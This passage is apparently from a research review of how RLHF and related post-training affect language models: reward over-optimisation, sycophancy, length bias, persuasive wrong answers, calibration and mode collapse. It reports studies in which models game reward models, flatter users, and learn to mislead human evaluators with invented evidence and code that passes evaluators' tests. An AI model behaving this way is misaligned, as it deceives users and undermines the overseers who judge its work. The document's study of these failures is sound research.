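The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less. In a separate toxicity test, it scored lowest for continuing the text naturally, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its answers may have been very short or degenerate.

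These tasks also fall outside the imitation argument, which concerns questions that a model answers from memory. TruthfulQA is closer to that. It asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and InstructGPT scored about twice as high as the SFT model. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, with sample questions and answers in the prompt, the results were:

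| Answers to TruthfulQA | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| True and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |

Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, and these accounted for most of its apparent improvement over GPT-3. InstructGPT gave far more answers that were both true and informative.

RLHF models invented more than one SFT model on tasks with supplied text, but gave better answers to questions about misconceptions. These results therefore don't show that RLHF makes models invent more in general. Neither test covers obscure facts, so the results can't settle whether imitating human answers teaches a model to make up such facts.

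### Reward over-optimisation

If training pushes the score a reward model gives to answers high enough, the answers stop improving and then get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation. Measuring it with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a stand-in for the judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human raters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

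They did this with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, but it still shifts the output away from the original model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

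- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and R is the gain in the gold score. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. For PPO, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The PPO formula works less well near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

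Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores selects equally for quality and for favourable noise, so the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. But under these assumptions the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score.

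The gold score falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A feature that correlated with quality in that data, such as length, may no longer do so at extreme values, but the proxy still rewards it. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest how this could affect factual accuracy, since their reward models could give high scores to false answers about unfamiliar things.

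Bigger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the best trade-off between the gold score and KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. InstructGPT's annotators gave poor ratings to models trained with a β of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. That makes sense if the penalty mainly controls how far training goes, because the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes when the penalty is too small and can't learn when it is too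 large.

Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

### What later work has found

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

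Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The idea resembles picking the best of many random draws. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log N. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't reliably identify an answer better than the best of those. Letting K grow well beyond log M therefore adds risk without adding information about what people prefer.

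To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact rule. If the rule is right, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter.

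Aouad and colleagues also cite studies in which developers reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers pessimistically. One of those studies concluded that combining reward models doesn't eliminate the problem.

The gold score is correct by definition in both sets of experiments with a gold reward model, but human annotators can be wrong. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward their mistakes too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball.

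## Errors that human approval rewards: flattery, length and false persuasion

Annotators can see at once whether an answer is friendly, detailed and confident, but they often can't check whether it is true. RLHF therefore reinforces the visible traits that annotators prefer, whether or not the answers are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, a person's approval of it and the reward model's prediction of that approval. In reward over-optimisation, only the reward model's prediction is wrong, so people can still recognise and reject bad answers. When people themselves approve of wrong answers, human evaluations will show an improvement even though the model has become worse.

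### Flattery in the preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised poems and arguments more when the user claimed to like them. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user questioned this, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this.

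"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

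RLHF can exaggerate even a slight preference. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the agreeable one wins 56% of comparisons, a model at RLHF's optimum with a β of 0.1 gives the agreeable one 92% of the time.

In another test, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer agreeing with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false answers were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues picked each one from 4,096 attempts, so these percentages don't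 show how often flattery wins in ordinary preference data.

### When optimisation amplifies flattery

A biased reward model doesn't always make a language model more sycophantic. Claude 2 gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and shifted less towards users' beliefs.

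Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when agreement increases. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees. At RLHF's optimum, that probability changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its other answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is large and training changes the model little, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. When β is small, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate these averages, so the group with the lower average reward can become more common instead.

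Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 3:

| β | m₁ (agreeing answers) | m₀ (corrections) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 30% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 71% |

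Light training against a reward model makes the language model slightly less sycophantic, but heavy training against the same reward model makes it far more sycophantic, even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average. This could partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model, although the two tests also used different starting models and prompts.

Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that these reward gaps predicted which way behaviour moved. They propose penalising agreeing answers just enough to keep agreement at the reference model's rate. In the example with a β of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.86. Developers would need some way to tell when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true statements. The penalty also leaves in place any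 sycophancy the reference model already had.

### Sycophancy in base models

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in base models. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, with and without a suggested answer such as "I think the answer is B".

Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, partly because they counted only changed answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, so the right answer has a lead of ln(80/10), or 2.1. If the user suggests the wrong answer and the probabilities become 60% and 30%, the lead falls by 1.4, to 0.7, but the model keeps its answer. A model that started at 50% and 25% would switch after the same fall. Post-training tends to widen these leads, so a post-trained model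 may change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim reduces the lead by just as much.

Yao and colleagues measured deference to claims in the prompt separately from giving in when a user objects. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's, so this kind of deference comes from pre-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint abandoned right answers more often than its base model did.

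Some of those checkpoints had been through SFT alone, so preference training can't be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that this behaviour grows mainly during preference training. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

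### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it. Users had complained that the chatbot praised any idea they had, even a plainly harmful one. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian outlet TechInsider, OpenAI admitted relying too heavily on users' momentary like-or-dislike ratings in post-training, and said the model had learned to please users instead of helping them.

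Such ratings measure how people feel just after reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice. The rater is also the person being flattered. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test, by contrast, judged replies to someone else's misconception, which should have made it easier for them to be objective.

In a later account that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus at the time. OpenAI's own diagnosis fits what we would expect from the preference data, though a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

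### Are newer models more sycophantic?

According to the headline of Gubailovsky's article on a Stanford study, models no longer invent references but flatter users more and more. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), the study in question, supports the first claim better than the second.

Researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over release dates and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original. They classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

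The high rate of invented references is one of the findings that no longer hold for newer models. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT put in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate for the most advanced models as at or approaching zero. Post-training therefore doesn't inevitably produce the high rates that Naboulsi measured in open models after SFT and DPO. But Queen and Zou compared finished models, so their results can't show which change in training or knowledge lowered the rate.

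Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception also no longer held, including the finding that models abandon right answers when challenged. The only form of sycophancy that had grown stronger was praise that follows the user's stated preference. Developers can use an answer key to train a model to defend a correct fact, but they have no answer key for the quality of a poem. This difference may explain why the two behaviours have moved in opposite directions, although Queen and Zou's data don't test this explanation.

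Researchers disagree about whether users want to be flattered. According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), a study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that sycophantic AI advice about relationships made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. But they trusted the advice more and were more willing to use the AI again.

Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports more reassuring results from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. The AI was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Schwardmann also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. This doesn't necessarily conflict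 with Queen and Zou's result, since overall sycophancy can stay level while one form grows.

### Longer answers

RLHF also tends to make answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets, then grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges. Within each group, the SFT and PPO answers were about equally long, so any difference in their scores had to come from something other than length.

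| Preference data | Average length before PPO | Average length after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange, technical questions | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD, conversations | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, longer answers account for almost the whole gain. That estimate is rough because few answers from the two models were similar in length, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty, the estimated share not due to length was still only 15.1%. The technical answers were already near the length limit before PPO, so added length could contribute less to their gain.

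Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the highest reward for a set length. OpenAI models judged the resulting answers against the SFT model's. The length-only model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

Any preference the judges had for longer answers can't fully explain the length-only model's wins. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the model's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

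The attempted fixes for long answers usually had drawbacks. On the WebGPT dataset, rescaling the rewards during training cut answers to 128 tokens, and the judges liked them almost as much as ordinary PPO's. On RLCD, the same method's answers won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

Correcting the reward model was no easier. In the WebGPT data, human annotators only slightly preferred longer answers, but the correlation between length and the reward model's scores was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. Adding artificial comparisons to the data halved the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

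Later developers have built corrections for length bias into the training loss. The version of DPO used for Tülu 3 divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that a long answer can't produce a large gap by adding up many small differences. AI judges also favour longer answers, a finding that Queen and Zou list among those that have weakened but still hold.

### Wrong answers that convince people

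Flattery and length are easy to see if someone looks for them. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes a model's mistakes harder to detect.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct decisions.

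Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. For programming, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

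RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose. The false approval rate is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
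| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model trained on similar arguments, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% before RLHF to 58.5% after it, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

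Before RLHF, the model also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program the model had written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set.

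Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The time limit matters when interpreting these figures. To read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, evaluators would have needed to cover well over a thousand words a minute, so they had to skim the passage and rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues tested only two tasks, and did not test evaluators with more time or greater expertise. The programming reward was also their own imitation of human checking, although it agreed with evaluators' decisions almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

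### When approval and accuracy rise together

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Human preferences can also improve accuracy, as InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA suggest. This may be because annotators can recognise or look up many of the misconceptions in that test. Sharma and colleagues' finding that people were better at choosing the truth when the misconception was easy fits this explanation. In their test of the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. It chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

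Giving raters more time is not enough. The people whose judgements trained Wen and colleagues' first reward model had no time limit, yet false approval still rose by 24 points. Access to good sources might help more, but neither study isolated the effect of time or sources. Researchers have also proposed giving raters AI-written criticisms, automatically generated tests or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these aids have not tested them on the kind of subtle errors that misled their evaluators.

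## Loss of variety and of calibrated confidence after post-training

Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers that earn more reward. As a result, the model gives fewer different answers and assigns a higher probability to the ones it gives, including wrong ones.

Suppose the model puts the little-known painter's birthplace at 60% Lyon and 40% Lille, and that the likelier city is right in 60% of such cases. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, "Lyon" earns 0.6 points on average and "Lille" earns 0.4. Training to the KL-penalised optimum with a β of 0.1 raises the probability of "Lyon" from 60% to 92%. Accuracy on such questions rises slightly, from 52% to 58%. But Lyon still has only a 60% chance of being right, and someone who asks ten times will see "Lille" about once instead of four times.

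### Calibration before and after post-training

A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model's curve is a diagonal line. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's curve for a multiple-choice test stayed close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's moved away from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

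Comparing calibration curves from before and after post-training doesn't show which stage made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one that had also been through DPO. It attributes the difference to the "proper" loss used in pre-training and SFT, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. DPO's loss doesn't have this property. Under the loss used in pre-training and SFT, if the answer "Lyon" is right in 60% of cases, a model that gives it 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 92% has a loss of 1.06.

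Models can also be poorly calibrated without post-training. The same study found that base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

### More confident errors in five model pairs

In the largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues put their 22,267 factual questions to five base models and the post-trained versions of those models. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, where confidence is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

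Right answers above 95% also became more common, so the multiples exaggerate the problem for someone who uses 95% as a cut-off. The share of answers above the cut-off that are wrong, calculated here from their counts, is more useful:

| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or more, base | Wrong answers at 95% or more, post-trained | Share wrong above the cut-off, base | Share wrong above the cut-off, post-trained |
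|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Among answers given with above 95% confidence, about 3% were wrong for the base models and up to a quarter were wrong for the post-trained ones. Two annotators checked 500 of the answers counted as errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements.

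Huang and colleagues also followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3:

| Stage | Right answers at 95% or more, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share wrong above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 63 | 4.1% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13.5% |

Every stage added confident wrong answers, and DPO added the most. Each stage also added a larger number of confident right answers, which is what we would expect if training raises the probability of the answer the model was already most likely to give, whether or not it is true.

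A second series, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is largely due to longer answers. The base model answered in about 3 tokens and the SFT model in 10 to 12. Many of these were filler words with several reasonable alternatives, which pulled the average probability below the 95% cut-off. With an 80% cut-off, the number of confident errors was slightly higher for the SFT model than for the base model.

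### How far to trust the counts

Prompt format accounts for part of the increase, as the earlier comparison with and without the chat template showed. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that confident errors remained 4.1 to 6 times as common without the template, but that range leaves out Mistral-7B. Their table, which includes it, gives a range of 4.1 to 13.7. They also describe the prompts in that test as identical, but the base models received an instruction and two sample questions with answers, while the post-trained models received only the question. The test therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the weights and the prompt.

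Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Confident errors for Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in the main comparison but only 10-fold in the test of prompt formats, although both used the chat template. Post-training lowers accuracy by about 8 to 11 points in the main comparison but raises it by about 9 to 15 points in the breakdown by dataset. Confident errors become much more common in all versions of the results, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

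Averaging token probabilities also overstates the model's confidence in its whole answer. If the three tokens of an answer average 95%, the probability of the whole answer is only about 86% (0.95³), so even a calibrated model could be wrong up to 14% of the time at the cut-off. Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models were wrong a quarter of the time, so they were clearly overconfident. The evidence is weaker for the two models that were wrong about 11% of the time.

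### When asking again stops helping

A common way to detect made-up answers is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

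Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. When they sampled ten new answers for each confident error, the model kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Sharpening would produce this result, because a model that answers "Lyon" 92% of the time will usually repeat that answer, whether or not the painter was born there.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites similar evidence from TruthfulQA. For 40% to 79% of the questions, every answer given after preference training had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for those questions, so it can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

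But the detailed results in *The Alignment Paradox* cover only answers that already had a confidence of at least 95%. Such answers will nearly always repeat, so the results don't show that sampling fails in general. A detector might still catch errors among the less confident answers, which are far more numerous. Even above 95%, the entropy of the model's final output probabilities retained some signal, scoring 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B.

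A simple classifier using Mistral-7B's internal activity did better, at about 0.8, and ten epochs of DPO hardly changed its score. The training seems to have removed signs of the model's uncertainty from its output but not from the layers below.

Huang and colleagues propose limiting how far DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, because DPO's loss on a pair with a single vote keeps falling as the gap widens. The limit cut confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight epochs, but only from 1,630 to 1,591 after one. It therefore mainly prevents the damage from training for too long.

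### The confidence that users read

Users judge a model's confidence from its wording, not its token probabilities. A model that always answers a question with "Probably Lyon" gives that answer a probability near 100%, even though the wording expresses doubt. Huang and colleagues asked models for only the name of a person, place or thing, so the models could not express doubt in words.

Some evidence suggests that post-trained models can still state their confidence usefully. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2023 work in which instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Both measures are imperfect, so the better one may still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a bias in which models are significantly more confident in an answer when it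 appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Telling a model to be cautious also has limits. When Huang and colleagues instructed one post-trained model to answer "I do not know" if it was unsure, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept 65.2% of its confident correct answers.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Leaving out such caveats can mislead people regardless of the model's token probabilities. The test covered finished products, so it can't show whether post-training caused the problem.

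The loss of calibrated probabilities also appears to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning on their own answers. For open-ended tasks, it used only the correct answers. The models' average calibration error afterwards was 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a model given further reinforcement learning. This kind of SFT avoids the problem in the imitation argument, because the model isn't copying someone who knows more than it does.

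### Which rewards favour calibration

In 2021, Leo Gao expected reinforcement learning to favour calibration, whereas imitation would make a model sound as sure as the people it copied. The results from GPT-4 and from Huang and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Whether they do depends on the reward and on what we mean by calibration. Consider again a model that thinks Lyon has a 60% chance of being right:

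| Reward | Best response | Does the response show the model's doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong or "I don't know" | "Lyon" | No |
| Approval from people who can't check the answer and like confidence | "Definitely Lyon" | No |
| 1 point if right, 0 for "I don't know", −3 if wrong | "I don't know" | Yes, but not how much |
| 1 point if right, minus the squared error of a stated probability | "Lyon, 60%" | Yes |

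To see why the last reward works, let p be the chance of being right and q the probability that the model states. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and it is smallest when q equals p. Stating 60% costs 0.24 points on average, while stating 92% costs about 0.34. This makes the penalty proper in the same sense as the SFT loss, and developers can train models with rewards of this kind.

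In all four rows, however, the best policy is to give one response every time. With a weak KL penalty, the token probabilities will approach 100% under all these rewards, including the one that trains the model to make perfectly calibrated statements. Poor token calibration after reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with Gao's expectation about how a model expresses doubt. That expectation fails when the reward gives no credit for admitting doubt, or favours confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 finding that reward models used with PPO often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct.

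### Mode collapse and text-davinci-002

Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse". The mode is the most probable answer, and a collapsed model gives little else. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities made up 75% of Gemma 3's answers when it was asked to name a city.

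The term "mode collapse" became popular through a misunderstanding. In November 2022, the AI company Conjecture published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", a post on the narrow, repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It later emerged that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. The post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, opens with a correction, though its observations of the model's behaviour still stand.

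According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had instead used the same human feedback data to fine-tune the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than RLHF models, and that some RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

Fine-tuning on highly rated samples can narrow a model's output much as training with a reward can. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and raters give top marks to one 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. If developers keep only the top-rated samples, 80% of the new training data will contain the favoured answer, and the model will learn to give it at that rate. So whether people's ratings determined what the model trained on matters more than whether the method is called SFT or RLHF.

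SFT on unselected examples has less predictable effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can start with too little variety or too much, and that SFT can raise or lower it towards the variety of the training examples. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the prediction of each token from variety in whole answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

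### RLHF and the variety of summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a controlled comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by PPO. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and they measured variety in three ways:

- In wording, by counting distinct sequences of words
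- In meaning, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about
- In logic, by checking how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another

RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning, but had no clear effect on the logical measure. Summaries of different posts also became a little more alike. The reward model alone doesn't explain this similarity between posts, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries didn't reduce variety between posts in wording or meaning.

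The result may not apply to every task. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the SFT and RLHF models. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers.

A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and also made the summaries worse. According to the formula for the optimum, a stronger penalty should preserve variety, so real PPO training may not come very close to that optimum.

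RLHF also had benefits. GPT-4, as judge, chose the RLHF model's answers over the SFT model's, and the RLHF model did better on multi-step instructions unlike those in training. For someone who needs one good summary, these benefits may matter more than variety.

### Why raters favour typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of variety to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a preference dataset, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

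Their model of this bias adds a bonus for typical text to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Substituting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their old probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and α is 0.5:

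| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
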